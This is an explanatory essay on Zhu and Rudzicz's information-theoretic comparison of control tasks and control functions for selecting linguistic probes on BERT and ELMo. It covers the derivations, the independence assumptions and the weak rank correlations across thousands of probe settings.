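# Zhu and Rudzicz's information-theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes

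## What a linguistic probe is, and two ways to control one

*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* is a short paper that Zining Zhu and Frank Rudzicz, of the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, presented in November 2020 at EMNLP, a major conference on natural language processing. A linguistic probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of language, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from the internal vectors of a neural network. A high score is hard to interpret because it may reflect the vectors or the classifier, and by 2020 two groups had proposed ways to control for this. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, replaced the labels the probe predicts, while Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, replaced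 the vectors it reads.

Zhu and Rudzicz's main claim is that these two safeguards have the same measurement error, apart from terms that do not affect the choice of probe. They support it with a derivation and an experiment in English, French and Spanish, in which they report that the two criteria rank more than 10,000 probe settings similarly. Later writers have mostly accepted the result with a qualification. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), for instance, limits the equivalence to "idealized randomization assumptions".

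### Words, vectors and bits

The word "love" is a noun in "love is blind", an example from Pimentel and colleagues, and a verb in "they love music". The vocabulary entry "love" is one word type, and these two occurrences are two word tokens. Part-of-speech tagging gives each token the label that fits it in its sentence, and nobody can do that reliably for "love" without looking at the neighbouring words.

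ELMo and BERT, the two language models in this dispute, turn each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that serves as the token's representation, R. The vector depends on the whole sentence, so "love" gets a different one in each of the two examples. To find out whether these vectors distinguish nouns from verbs, a researcher freezes the network, collects its vectors for a hand-tagged corpus, and trains a classifier, called a probe, to predict the tag, T, from the vector alone. The researcher then tests the probe on sentences that were not used in training. The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies the vector by a matrix and turns the result into one probability per tag. A multilayer perceptron adds one or more hidden layers, each with a nonlinear step, and can fit much more complicated patterns.

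The usual score is accuracy, the share of tokens that get the right tag. The theory needs something finer, and measures in bits.

Entropy is the average uncertainty about the tag before anyone has looked at anything else:

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

Suppose that a toy corpus contains only tokens of "love", half of them nouns and half verbs. Its entropy is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. (Real corpora have more tags. For the English corpus of Pimentel and colleagues, with 16 of them, the figure is 3.61 bits.)

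Mutual information is the number of bits of uncertainty that the representation removes:

I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R)

H(T|R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the vector. Suppose the "love" vectors fall into two clusters, one with nine nouns to every verb and the other with nine verbs to every noun. Someone who knows the cluster still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

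Cross-entropy loss is the average number of bits that a probe's predicted probabilities need to encode the true tags. A probe that put 90% on the likelier tag in each cluster would have a loss of 0.47 bits, and no probe could do better. Now suppose the training went less well and the probe puts only 70% on it. Its best guesses are the same as before, so its accuracy is still 90%, but its loss is 0.64 bits. The extra 0.17 bits are the KL divergence, the part of the loss that comes from the mismatch between the probe's probabilities and the true ones:

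cross-entropy loss = H(T|R) + KL

KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match. A researcher sees only the total loss of 0.64 and can't split it into its two parts, because the true probabilities for a real corpus are unknown. A flawless probe on somewhat poorer vectors would give the same loss.

### The control task

In *Probing Classifiers*, a survey of the method, Belinkov (2021) imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. The score can't be judged without something to compare it with. Researchers had already compared trained networks with randomly initialised ones, which shows what the network's training added. That comparison doesn't directly measure how much the probe itself contributes to the score.

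Hewitt and Liang worried that a probe could memorise the tag for each word. Most English words, unlike "love", have one usual tag. If the vector still reveals which word it came from, a probe with enough capacity can work as a dictionary, with one entry per word type, and tag very well even if the network has developed nothing like a distinction between nouns and verbs. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post that accompanied the paper, points out that nobody concludes a camera has learned to classify images just because someone can train a classifier on its photographs.

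To measure the capacity for this, they built a second task from the first. They randomly assigned each word type a label from the real task's 45 tags, in roughly the same proportions, and gave every token of that type the same label in every sentence. If "love" was assigned "preposition", it had that label in both "love is blind" and "they love music". They then trained the same kind of probe on the same vectors to predict these labels. Because the labels follow no rule, the probe has to identify each word and memorise its label. It can predict the labels of words that never occurred in training only by chance, which limits its score.

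Selectivity is the difference between the two results:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On this view, a good probe scores high on the real task and low on the control task. Hewitt and Liang made this comparison using the first layer of ELMo and the Penn Treebank, a hand-annotated corpus of English.

| Probe (Hewitt and Liang) | Real tags (%) | Control labels (%) | Selectivity |
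|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank-10 matrix | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units, dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large perceptron beats the linear probe by 0.1 points on real tags and by 21.6 points on arbitrary labels. Hewitt and Liang concluded that its small advantage on real tags may come from its greater capacity rather than from anything in ELMo. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the most popular way to restrain a probe, made no useful difference. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely reduced accuracy on real tags and nearly quadrupled selectivity. Training on fewer sentences also helped, presumably because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than thousands of separate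 facts.

Selectivity also changed the comparison between ELMo's first and second layers. Earlier studies had found that probes tag more accurately from the first layer, and the linear probe did too, at 97.2% against 96.6%. But its selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggested a rival explanation for the first layer's higher accuracy, though they did not claim to have confirmed it. The first layer is closer to the input, which may make it easier to tell which word a vector came from, and probes may exploit this.

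Those figures are also hard to reconcile with the statement in their abstract that control tasks "can only be learned by the probe itself". Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives the linear probe a control accuracy of 71.2% on the first layer and 65.2% on the second, although the probe's design is the same and only the vectors differ. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a larger effect of this kind. With all three of its probing methods, control accuracy fell substantially when a randomly initialised model replaced the trained one. Control accuracy therefore measures how well a given probe can memorise from given vectors, so selectivity depends on both. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, still presents control tasks and selectivity as the way to check whether a probe's accuracy is meaningful.

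### The control function

Pimentel and colleagues keep the original labels and transform the representation instead. They treat probing as an attempt to estimate I(T;R), and think a control should show how much of that information was available from something simpler. Their control function, c, can be any function of the representation. The data-processing inequality guarantees that applying c can lose information about the tag but never add any.

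The functions they used remove context in two steps. The first maps a token's vector back to its word type, which is possible in principle because two tokens in different sentences almost never get exactly the same vector. The second looks up a fixed vector for that type, so "love" has the same vector in every sentence. In one version, the fixed vector came from fastText, which learns one vector per word from large amounts of text. In the other, it was a one-hot code, which only identifies the word. They then trained one probe on BERT's vectors and another on the context-free vectors, using the true tags for both.

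Information gain is the difference in mutual information:

G(T, R, c) = I(T;R) − I(T;c(R)) = H(T|c(R)) − H(T|R)

The entropy of the tags cancels, so the gain is the uncertainty about the tag given the context-free vector minus the uncertainty given the contextual one. In the toy corpus every token is "love", so the context-free vector is always the same and removes no uncertainty, and the gain is the full 0.53 bits. With real data neither uncertainty is known, so the probes' losses on test sentences are used instead.

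The test covered eleven languages, from Basque to Urdu, with a multilingual version of BERT. In English, the original 3.61 bits of uncertainty about the tag fell to 0.23 with BERT and 0.39 with fastText, an estimated gain of 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total. BERT beat fastText in five languages: Korean (0.27 bits), English (0.16), Marathi (0.14), Urdu (0.09) and Czech (0.02). In the other six, fastText did as well or better. BERT beat the one-hot code in all eleven languages, by 7% to 31% of the total. Pimentel and colleagues took these results to mean that a word's identity already determines most of its tagging, which makes part-of-speech tagging a poor test of what context contributes. On a second task, naming the grammatical relation between a word and the word it depends on, BERT beat fastText in all eleven languages, though never by much more than 12%.

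Six estimates at or below zero look like a contradiction, since the true gain cannot be negative. The explanation is in the loss. Each probe's loss includes its own KL divergence, so

estimated gain = true gain + KL (control probe) − KL (BERT probe)

Both divergences would vanish with unlimited data and ideal training, but they remain with a finite treebank. The BERT probe's task may well be harder, because it must extract both the word's identity and what the context adds from a single vector that mixes them, while fastText supplies the word directly. In Turkish, 0.36 bits remained with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. If the true gain is at least zero, the BERT probe's excess loss must be at least 0.13 bits larger than the fastText probe's, leaving sampling noise aside. A small corpus can't be the full explanation, because Marathi has the least training data (about 3,000 tokens) and a positive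 estimate, though its test set of 412 tokens makes this weak evidence.

The error can also inflate a gain. Pimentel and colleagues roughly estimate that 0.26 bits of uncertainty remain in English once the word type is known, though they warn that this is probably too low. If it were right, 0.13 of the fastText probe's 0.39 bits would be that probe's own excess loss, nearly as much as the whole English gain.

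For each estimate, Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 models with random choices of depth, width and dropout, kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy loss on validation data, and then computed the information gain. They used validation loss to choose a probe and reported information gain as a result about BERT and a language. Hewitt and Liang, by contrast, used selectivity to pick settings. Zhu and Rudzicz were the ones who turned information gain into a selection criterion, although they note that Pimentel and colleagues had chosen their probes by loss.

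### The dispute over memorising

Both groups thought a probe needs a controlled baseline, but they disagreed about whether a probe that can memorise word types is a bad one.

Hewitt and Liang had asked whether high accuracy shows that the representation encodes linguistic structure, or only that the probe "just learned the task". Pimentel and colleagues called this a false dichotomy. Their argument starts from the equation for the loss. On fresh data a probe's average loss cannot fall below H(T|R), however large the probe is, so H(T) minus the loss can never overstate the mutual information. In the toy corpus the badly trained probe gives an estimate of 0.36 bits, the ideal one gives 0.53, and no amount of extra capacity can push the estimate past that. To learn the task from the vectors just is to find the information in them. It follows that the best-performing probe is always preferable,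 whatever its size, and that a researcher who insists on a simple probe accepts a worse estimate for no reason. (Zhu and Rudzicz use much the same equation to defend the dichotomy.)

Pimentel and colleagues also objected to the control task. It removes ambiguity by giving every "love" the same label, and it assigns the labels arbitrarily, so the result looks nothing like a language. The best possible solution is a lookup table with no learned parameters, which returns the label a word had in training, or the most common label if the word is unknown. Selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, and they saw no reason to want that, because learning words is largely a matter of memory.

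The two sides also interpret the same errors in opposite ways. Hewitt and Liang noticed that the perceptron often tagged singular names ending in -s, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural proper nouns, and that the linear probe made this mistake much less often. They suspected that the perceptron, being more flexible, was combining separate cues, plural ending and proper name, into a distinction of its own making. Pimentel and colleagues replied that the perceptron is more accurate overall and so misleads less often. Both interpretations have little evidence behind them. Hewitt and Liang offered theirs as a hypothesis, and the overall difference in tagging accuracy is the 0.1 points in the table.

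Pimentel and colleagues are right about the bound. A more accurate probe gives a better estimate of how much information the vectors contain. But the problem with the camera remains, because photographs also contain plenty of information about what is in them, and a strong enough classifier will find it. Pimentel and colleagues accept this consequence, and even argue that BERT's vectors hold no more information about syntax than the sentence does. They allow that people who prefer simple probes may instead be interested in ease of extraction, meaning how simply, or from how little data, a probe can recover the information. They knew of hardly any attempt to define this rigorously, and left it to future work.

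Still, the two controls work similarly in practice. Both compare the real result with one where context can't help the probe, either because the labels ignore it or because the vectors no longer contain it. Hewitt and Liang subtract accuracies and Pimentel and colleagues subtract losses, which makes the two hard to compare directly, so Zhu and Rudzicz first restate selectivity in terms of loss.

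## Deriving the equivalence and testing its assumption

To defend the distinction between a rich representation and a probe that has learned the task, Zhu and Rudzicz replace H(T|R) in the equation for the loss with H(T) − I(T;R):

loss = H(T) − I(T;R) + KL

The entropy H(T) depends only on the labels, so a low loss can come from high mutual information, which is a property of the representation, or from a low KL divergence, which is a property of the probe. Zhu and Rudzicz hold that these are exactly the two alternatives in Hewitt and Liang's question.

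### Two causes of a low loss

Suppose a task has 1 bit of entropy. One representation contains 0.8 bits of information about the label, and its probe has a KL divergence of 0.3 bits. Another contains only 0.6 bits, but its probe has a divergence of 0.1 bits. Both probes have a loss of 0.5 bits, so a researcher who sees only the losses can't tell which representation contains more information about the label.

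This ambiguity affects comparisons, such as which of two layers contains more information. By Pimentel and colleagues' bound, however, a loss of 0.5 still guarantees that each representation contains at least 0.5 bits of information.

Many probing studies aim to compare representations, and small differences in training can reverse the result. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, trained the same kind of probe on two layers of ELMo with several random seeds. The first layer scored higher on part-of-speech tags with one seed (97.48% against 97.31%), and the second layer scored higher with another (97.48% against 97.38%). The vectors were the same each time, so the reversal must come from the training of the probes.

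Some of the disagreement is about whether "or" is exclusive. Pimentel and colleagues note that their objection assumes Hewitt and Liang meant an exclusive "or", while Zhu and Rudzicz explicitly defend a non-exclusive one. The equation allows a probe to have both rich vectors and a low divergence.

The match with Hewitt and Liang's question is also looser than Zhu and Rudzicz suggest. The dictionary-like probe that worried Hewitt and Liang relies on the word's identity, which is information about the tag. When Pimentel and colleagues gave a probe only a one-hot code for each English word, the uncertainty about the tag fell from 3.61 bits to 0.64. If BERT's vectors reveal which word they came from, those 2.97 bits are part of I(T;R), and a dictionary probe succeeds because of the information term. The equation therefore doesn't separate grammatical structure from memorised words, although it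 does separate information from imperfect training.

Zhu and Rudzicz say that a good probe minimises the KL divergence, and that choosing probes by loss alone is insufficient for this. They are right when the probes use two different representations, but loss is sufficient when the probes share one, because H(T) − I(T;R) is then the same for every probe and the probe with the lowest loss also has the lowest divergence.

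### The error of each control

Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity in terms of accuracy, while Zhu and Rudzicz derive the error for a version measured in bits of loss. The two versions can disagree because a probe's probabilities can get worse while its accuracy stays the same.

Let C be the random label in the control task. The same equation applies to it:

control loss = H(C) − I(C;R) + KL(control task)

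Subtracting the loss on the real labels gives

control loss − real loss = I(T;R) − KL(real) + KL(control task) + [H(C) − H(T) − I(C;R)]

The aim is to measure I(T;R), and everything else on the right is error. The entropies H(C) and H(T) are constants. Zhu and Rudzicz then assume that the control label is independent of the representation, which makes I(C;R) zero. (They write the term as a constant, having left out a logarithm.) The difference in loss therefore falls short of I(T;R) by

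Δh = KL(real) − KL(control task) + constant

This is their equation 1. Their equation 2 gives the error of the control function, and it needs no independence assumption. It is the same error that explained the negative estimates for Turkish and other languages. The estimated gain falls short of the true one by

Δp = KL(real) − KL(control function)

The two errors have the same form. Both are small when the probe approximates the true probabilities about equally well on the real task and on the control, because the two divergences then roughly cancel.

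Δh and Δp are errors in measuring different quantities, though. Δh is the distance from I(T;R), while Δp is the distance from the information gain, which is I(T;R) minus the information that remains after the control function is applied. In Pimentel and colleagues' figures for English, the mutual information is at least 3.38 bits and the estimated gain is 0.16. The difference matters a great deal when reporting a value, but it doesn't affect the choice between probes for one representation, because the remaining information is the same for all of them.

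An appendix takes the last step. Subtracting one error from the other gives

Δh − Δp = constant − KL(control task) + KL(control function)

The KL(real) terms cancel if both criteria use the same probe settings, since the real task is the same in both. To handle the remaining divergences, Zhu and Rudzicz assume that both controls are perfectly random, meaning that the control label is independent of the vector and the control vector is independent of the real label. A probe can then do no better than predict each label with its overall frequency, and they assume that the control probes do this. The remaining divergences then measure only how far the predicted frequencies are from the actual ones, and Zhu and Rudzicz call them irrelevant terms in the appendix.

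The appendix has minor errors, which also appear in the published EMNLP version. Its formulas for the divergences lack logarithms, and all four KL terms in the difference have the wrong sign. The conclusion still holds, because it doesn't depend on the sign of terms that don't affect the choice of probe.

The assumption about the control probes is more of a problem. Even when the labels are independent of the vectors, whether a probe ignores the vectors depends on the probe and its training. A large probe trained on limited data may fit accidental patterns between vectors and random labels, and it will then have a higher loss on new sentences than a probe that predicts only the label frequencies. In that case, the leftover terms depend on the probe.

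### Are the controls independent?

For the control task, independence does not follow from the definition of the control, contrary to what Zhu and Rudzicz say. Hewitt and Liang define the control label as "a deterministic function of the word type", so if the vector reveals the word type, it also determines the control label. I(C;R) then equals H(C), its largest possible value, whereas the derivation sets it to zero.

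The assumption is true before the random labels are drawn, when the vector for "love" gives no hint of which label "love" will get. But the researcher draws the labels once and uses the same assignment for training and testing, so anyone who can recognise "love" and has seen its label in training knows its label in testing.

Hewitt and Liang intended this. They write that their control task has "strong non-linguistic structure", and contrast it with earlier experiments in which other researchers gave each example its own random label to see whether a neural network could memorise pure noise. The perfectly random control in the appendix is much closer to that noise.

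The control function has a similar problem. The context-free vectors of Pimentel and colleagues preserve the word's identity. According to their English results, the fastText vectors contain at least 3.22 bits of information about the label, though they are supposed to be independent of it. Replacing fastText with a random vector for each word type wouldn't make the vectors independent of the label either, because different words would still have different vectors and a probe could learn which tag goes with each vector.

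Measurements on real models confirm that control labels depend on the vectors. Voita and Titov calculated how many bits it takes to send a list of labels to someone who already has the vectors, including the bits needed to describe the probe. Using ELMo's vectors, they compressed Hewitt and Liang's control labels by a factor of 8 to 19, depending on the layer, compared with a code that treats all 45 labels as equally likely. Unequal label frequencies can't explain this, because they would have to bring the entropy down to about 0.7 bits, and even the coarser set of 16 English tags has an entropy of 3.61 bits. Mutual information limits how much vectors can help to compress labels, so the mutual information between these labels and vectors is high.

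*Probing via Prompting* tested the assumption differently, comparing a prompting method, in which the language model itself produces the tag, with a linear probe and a multilayer perceptron. On a randomly initialised GPT-2, prompting was the worst of the three at predicting real tags, which suggested that it learns little on its own. Yet on the trained model it had the lowest selectivity. To resolve the contradiction, the researchers ran the control task on the random model too, to check whether control accuracy depends on the probe alone.

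| Method | Control accuracy, trained GPT-2 (%) | Control accuracy, random GPT-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 74.48 | 7.66 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 69.58 | 45.71 |
| Linear probe | 48.75 | 35.76 |

Always guessing the most common control label would score 6.58%. If the labels were independent of the vectors, no method could do better than that on new sentences. Both probes did far better with both models, which is enough to rule out independence.

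The fall from 69.58% to 45.71% is harder to interpret. In principle, the word's identity is still in the random model's vectors, and it may just be harder to extract. Hewitt and Liang's results fit this explanation, although the effect there goes the other way. They ran an untrained network on top of ELMo's trained word vectors, and a linear probe reached a control accuracy of 75.7%, against 71.2% with ELMo's trained first layer. The random GPT-2 had no trained word vectors to start from. Control accuracy seems to depend on how accessible the word's identity is, whether or not the upper layers are trained.

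In some tasks the control labels are easier to predict than the real ones. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, trained linear probes on 19 training checkpoints of two Pythia models, open language models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Two of their twelve tasks were to predict a word's distance from the word it depends on and its depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. On both tasks, selectivity was negative at every checkpoint in both models. Wang and colleagues explain that a linear probe can easily recover the word's identity from the vectors, and this identity determines the control label, while distance and depth depend more on the rest of the sentence.

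If the control labels were independent, control accuracy could hardly exceed accuracy on the real task. It would be no higher than the rate for guessing the most common label, and a probe on the real task can always guess too. Older models also show this result. Hewitt and Liang had built a control task for predicting which word another word depends on by assigning each word type a fixed rule, such as always pointing to the first word of the sentence. Their perceptron scored 93.0% on these rules and 92.3% on the real dependencies.

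### What happens to the choice of probe

Equation 1 still holds if independence fails, as long as the representation stays the same. I(C;R) is no longer zero, but it doesn't depend on the probe, so it becomes part of the constant. Dropping the KL divergence on the control task is harder to justify. If the vector determines the control label, no uncertainty about the label remains, so the whole control loss is KL divergence. The loss then measures how badly the probe memorises, which varied widely among Hewitt and Liang's probes.

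In the earlier example, the representation has 0.8 bits of information about a 1-bit label. We assume that the control label also has 1 bit of entropy. A small probe has a KL divergence of 0.3 bits on the real task, and a large one has 0.2 bits. With an ideally random control, both probes have a control loss of 1 bit. With word-type labels, the small probe has a divergence of 0.7 bits on the control task because it memorises poorly, and the large one has 0.1 bits because it memorises well.

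| Bits | Small probe | Large probe | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the real task | 0.5 | 0.4 | Large |
| Ideal control loss minus real loss | 0.5 | 0.6 | Large |
| Word-type control loss minus real loss | 0.2 | −0.3 | Small |

With an ideal control task, every probe has the same control loss. The criterion is then a constant minus the real loss, so ranking probes by it gives the same order as ranking them by real loss alone. The same is true of an ideal control function, where the control loss is H(T) for every probe. It is also true when probes are compared by accuracy, since every probe would get the same accuracy on the control.

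Under the assumption that makes the two controls equivalent, neither changes how probes rank by loss alone. A control can change which probe is selected only if probes differ in how well they do on it, and the appendix assumes they don't. This undercuts Zhu and Rudzicz's recommendation to select probes with a control mechanism instead of relying on loss. Belinkov's survey reports the two criteria as "almost equivalent, both theoretically and empirically". The theoretical claim is correct for controls that don't change the ranking, but the derivation doesn't show whether the controls researchers actually use are equivalent.

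A better argument for a control is that a probe's errors on the two tasks may cancel. Suppose that word identity alone provides 0.6 of the 0.8 bits, so that the true information gain is 0.2. If the small probe has a divergence of 0.3 on the context-free vectors too, its estimated gain is also 0.2. The large probe, with a divergence of 0.1 on those vectors, gives an estimate of 0.1, although it comes closer to the true probabilities on both tasks. But picking the probe with the largest difference doesn't select for errors that cancel. If the small probe's divergence on the context-free vectors were 0.5, its estimated gain would rise to 0.4, twice the true value, and this criterion would favor it even more.

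Pimentel and colleagues avoid rewarding bad control probes because they optimise the two probes separately. The appendix has to give both probes the same settings, so a probe can be selected because it does badly on the control. Two word-type controls might still tend to reward the same failures, since a probe that is poor at memorising arbitrary labels may also be poor at learning each word's usual tag. The derivation can't show that they do, so the case for equivalence in practice depends on the experiment.

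## Comparing the two criteria across 10,000 probe settings

Zhu and Rudzicz trained probes with thousands of settings, scored each setting by selectivity and by information gain, and compared the two rankings. Both criteria mostly led to the same general choices, but the rank correlations were only 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. The published results omit the pair of scores that the derivation is about.

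### The set-up

Zhu and Rudzicz took the text from Universal Dependencies, a collection of annotated corpora in many languages, and the vectors from multilingual BERT. Where BERT splits a word into pieces, they averaged the vectors of the pieces. They took the part-of-speech labels from spaCy, a software library with an automatic tagger. If these labels were the tagger's own output, the probes were trained to reproduce its labels, including its mistakes, rather than human annotations.

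For each setting, Zhu and Rudzicz trained one probe on the real task, one on the control task and one on the control function, which replaced BERT's vectors with random ones. The probes were multilayer perceptrons with varying numbers of layers and units, down to a linear probe with no hidden layer. They drew the random labels and vectors once, from a uniform distribution, before all the experiments. From each run they kept the version with the lowest loss on development data and measured its loss and accuracy on test data. They averaged the results over four random seeds (73, 421, 9973 and 361091).

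| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Learning rate (the size of each update) | 0.0001, 0.00005, 0.00003, 0.00001, 0.000005, 0.000003 |
| Maximum training steps | 1,500; 3,000; 6,000; 12,000; 24,000; 96,000; no limit |
| Weight decay (a penalty on large weights) | 0, 0.01, 0.1, 1.0 |

Zhu and Rudzicz varied weight decay only with the limit at 24,000 training steps, and varied the limit with no weight decay. That gives 60 combinations for each network shape, so reaching 10,000 settings in three languages would take at least 56 shapes, unless the total counts seeds or tasks separately. The paper doesn't include a full list of shapes or the batch size, but 24,000 steps were about four passes through the data, which works out to roughly 30 words per step in English.

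More importantly, Zhu and Rudzicz don't specify in the paper whether each word token got its own random label and vector or all tokens of a word type shared them, though they name a public code repository, InfoProbe. The appendix assumes there is nothing to learn, which holds only if each token has its own values. If the values are shared, a probe can memorise them, as in Hewitt and Liang's control task.

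### Tuning advice

Under both criteria, stopping before 24,000 steps could make a probe worse, while training for longer helped little. A weight decay of 0.01 worked better than larger values. Smaller probes generally did better, but the smallest did not do best. With no weight decay, probes with one hidden layer of 40 to 80 units did better than both larger probes and linear ones.

Hewitt and Liang had found linear probes the most selective, and when they used a hidden layer, they shrank it to 10 units. They also found that early stopping had little effect on selectivity in part-of-speech tagging. The step counts aren't directly comparable, because 24,000 steps were nearly ten passes through the data in their experiment and four in Zhu and Rudzicz's. But Hewitt and Liang's shortest runs lasted less than one pass, well within the range that Zhu and Rudzicz warn against. The findings may differ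 because Zhu and Rudzicz's probes learned slowly. Their highest learning rate was 0.0001, a tenth of the rate Wang and colleagues use for linear probes.

The disagreement about linear probes may come from how the control labels were assigned. Larger probes lose selectivity when they can memorise one label per word type, but they would not have had this disadvantage if Zhu and Rudzicz gave every token its own label. This explanation is only a guess, because the two experiments also used different language models and tag sets.

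This matters because researchers still compare the two kinds of probe by selectivity. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), a study of newer language models, subtracts the selectivity of a linear probe from that of a probe with 64 hidden units. It interprets a negative difference as a sign that the larger probe has picked up spurious patterns. Hewitt and Liang's findings suggest that the difference will usually be negative, while Zhu and Rudzicz's suggest that it will usually be positive.

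### Four scores and their correlations

Selectivity and information gain differ both in the control they use and in whether they measure accuracy or loss. Zhu and Rudzicz recorded all four combinations for each setting:

| | Difference in accuracy | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Control task | t_acc (selectivity) | t_ent |
| Control function | f_acc | f_ent (information gain) |

The accuracy scores are real accuracy minus control accuracy, and the loss scores are control loss minus real loss, so higher is better for all four.

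They compared the scores by Spearman correlation, which depends only on the order of the settings. To calculate it, one ranks the settings by each score and takes the difference d between the two ranks of each setting. With n settings and no ties,

Spearman correlation = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The same order gives 1, the reverse order gives −1, and unrelated orders give about 0. If one score ranks four probes 1, 2, 3, 4 and another ranks them 2, 1, 4, 3, the correlation is 0.6. These are Zhu and Rudzicz's results:

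| Language | t_acc and f_ent | t_acc and t_ent | f_acc and f_ent | Tags | Tokens (training / development / test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.1615 | 0.1334 | 0.1763 | 17 | 177k / 22k / 22k |
| French | 0.0906 | 0.0606 | 0.1295 | 15 | 303k / 31k / 8k |
| Spanish | 0.1360 | 0.0560 | 0.1254 | 16 | 341k / 33k / 11k |

The first column of correlations compares selectivity with information gain. The squared correlation, which is the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for, is about 3% in English, 1% in French and 2% in Spanish. If the scores follow a roughly bell-shaped joint distribution, the two criteria rank two randomly chosen settings in the same order about 55% of the time in English and 53% in French, compared with 50% by chance. With thousands of settings, correlations of this size are probably not due to chance, but they are far too weak to support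 the abstract's claim that the criteria "highly agree with each other".

Zhu and Rudzicz compare the first column's correlations with those in the other two, which keep the control the same and only switch between accuracy and loss. They treat these two columns as a very strong baseline. The first column also switches the control, but its correlations are no lower overall. They fall between the two baselines in English and French and above both in Spanish. So changing the control produced no visible disagreement beyond what came from switching between accuracy and loss. That is a fair point, but the baseline correlations are only 0.06 to 0.18. Accuracy and loss barely agree, so similar correlations in the first column are weak evidence that the two controls are equivalent.

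The table also shows that the controls were not ideal. Ideal controls would leave the ranking by plain accuracy or plain loss unchanged, so all three correlations in a row would be equal, but in Spanish they range from 0.056 to 0.136. At least one control result must therefore have varied between settings, whether through memorisation, poor training or noise.

### The missing comparison

All three published correlations compare an accuracy score with a loss score. The derivation is about loss alone, so its direct test is the correlation between t_ent and f_ent, which is missing from the table. The real loss cancels when one score is subtracted from the other:

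t_ent − f_ent = control-task loss − control-function loss

If both controls are perfectly random and the probes ignore them, the right-hand side is a constant and the correlation must be 1. The published numbers barely constrain its actual value, since the two English correlations that involve t_acc are consistent with anything from −0.96 to almost 1.

A replication should report this correlation for each language, along with the one between t_acc and f_acc, which is also missing. A high correlation wouldn't be enough to show that the criteria are equivalent, because t_ent and f_ent both include the same real loss, and if the control losses hardly vary, the scores will agree for that reason alone. So a replication should also correlate each score with plain loss, and the two control losses with each other. The best evidence for equivalence would be that both criteria differ from plain loss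 in the same way.

It would also help to know how consistent each score is across seeds. Researchers could rank the settings by selectivity using two of the seeds, and again using the other two. If those rankings correlate at only 0.2, the correlation of 0.16 between selectivity and information gain is close to the highest anyone could expect. If they correlate at 0.9, the two criteria really do disagree. It would also be useful to compare Voita and Titov's description length, the number of bits needed to send the labels and the probe. They found it stable across ten probe settings, whereas accuracy was not.

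Zhu and Rudzicz plotted the scores against training steps, weight decay and network size, but not against each other. For weight decay, they plotted only the learning rate with the highest accuracy, whereas the correlations cover the whole sweep. This may be why they saw consistent trends in the plots although the correlations are weak. A scatter plot of t_ent against f_ent, with one dot per setting, coloured by network size and learning rate, would show where the disagreement comes from. It might come from badly trained probes that nobody would choose, or from good probes with nearly identical scores. Since a researcher normally needs just one probe, a replication should also report which setting ranks first under each criterion and how well that probe performs on the real task.

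### How much data a comparison needs

Near-ties are likely in an experiment of this size. The French test set has about 8,000 tokens, so a difference of 0.1 percentage points in accuracy amounts to about eight tokens. Two years later, *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, again including Rudzicz, 2022) proposed a way to estimate how much data is needed to distinguish two probing configurations, each made up of a task, a language model and a probe.

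The method starts with a small pilot study that measures the gap in accuracy between the two configurations. If neither accuracy can be off by more than half the gap, their order can't flip. A standard result from learning theory limits the likely error for a given amount of training data, and solving it for the number of training examples gives

n = 2 ln(2|F|/δ) / (gap/2)²

Here |F| is the number of different probes that training could produce, and δ is the accepted risk that the limit fails, which Zhu and Rudzicz set at one in 100 million. Halving the gap requires four times as much data.

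In one case study, Zhu and colleagues used a linear probe to tell past-tense from present-tense sentences. They compared BERT with GloVe, an older method that gives each word type one fixed vector. A pilot with 256 training and 64 test sentences showed a gap of 3.44 points, for which the formula gave a recommended training size of 324,563 sentences. When they repeated the comparison with different amounts of data, only 16,384 training and 4,096 test sentences were enough to detect the difference reliably, though 1,024 test sentences were too few. A larger pilot with 4,096 test sentences happened to show a gap of only 0.91 points, which raised the recommended training size to 4.6 million.

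The formula also contains a counting error. A linear probe on BERT's vectors has 769 weights, and each can take 2³² values. Zhu and colleagues multiply 2³² by 769, but the number of possible probes is 2³² raised to the power of 769. Correcting this raises the recommendation from 324,563 to about 115 million, which is useless as a guide when 16,384 were enough.

Their check on the recommendations doesn't depend on this formula and is the better tool. It uses McNemar's test, which looks only at the test examples that exactly one of the two probes gets right. If the first probe alone is right on b examples and the second alone on c, the statistic is

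(b − c)² / (b + c)

Suppose b is 60 and c is 40 in a test set of 1,000. The statistic is 4.0, just above the usual threshold of 3.84 for significance at the 5% level. Statistical power is the chance of detecting a real difference. To estimate it, one draws many samples from the test data and counts how often the result is significant. Zhu and colleagues aim for power of at least 80%.

They did not find enough evidence of a difference between a linear probe and a perceptron with 20 hidden units at detecting whether two words in a sentence had been swapped, even with about 65,600 training and 16,400 test sentences. The formula still recommended between 800,000 and 7.8 million training sentences, numbers that they call meaningless.

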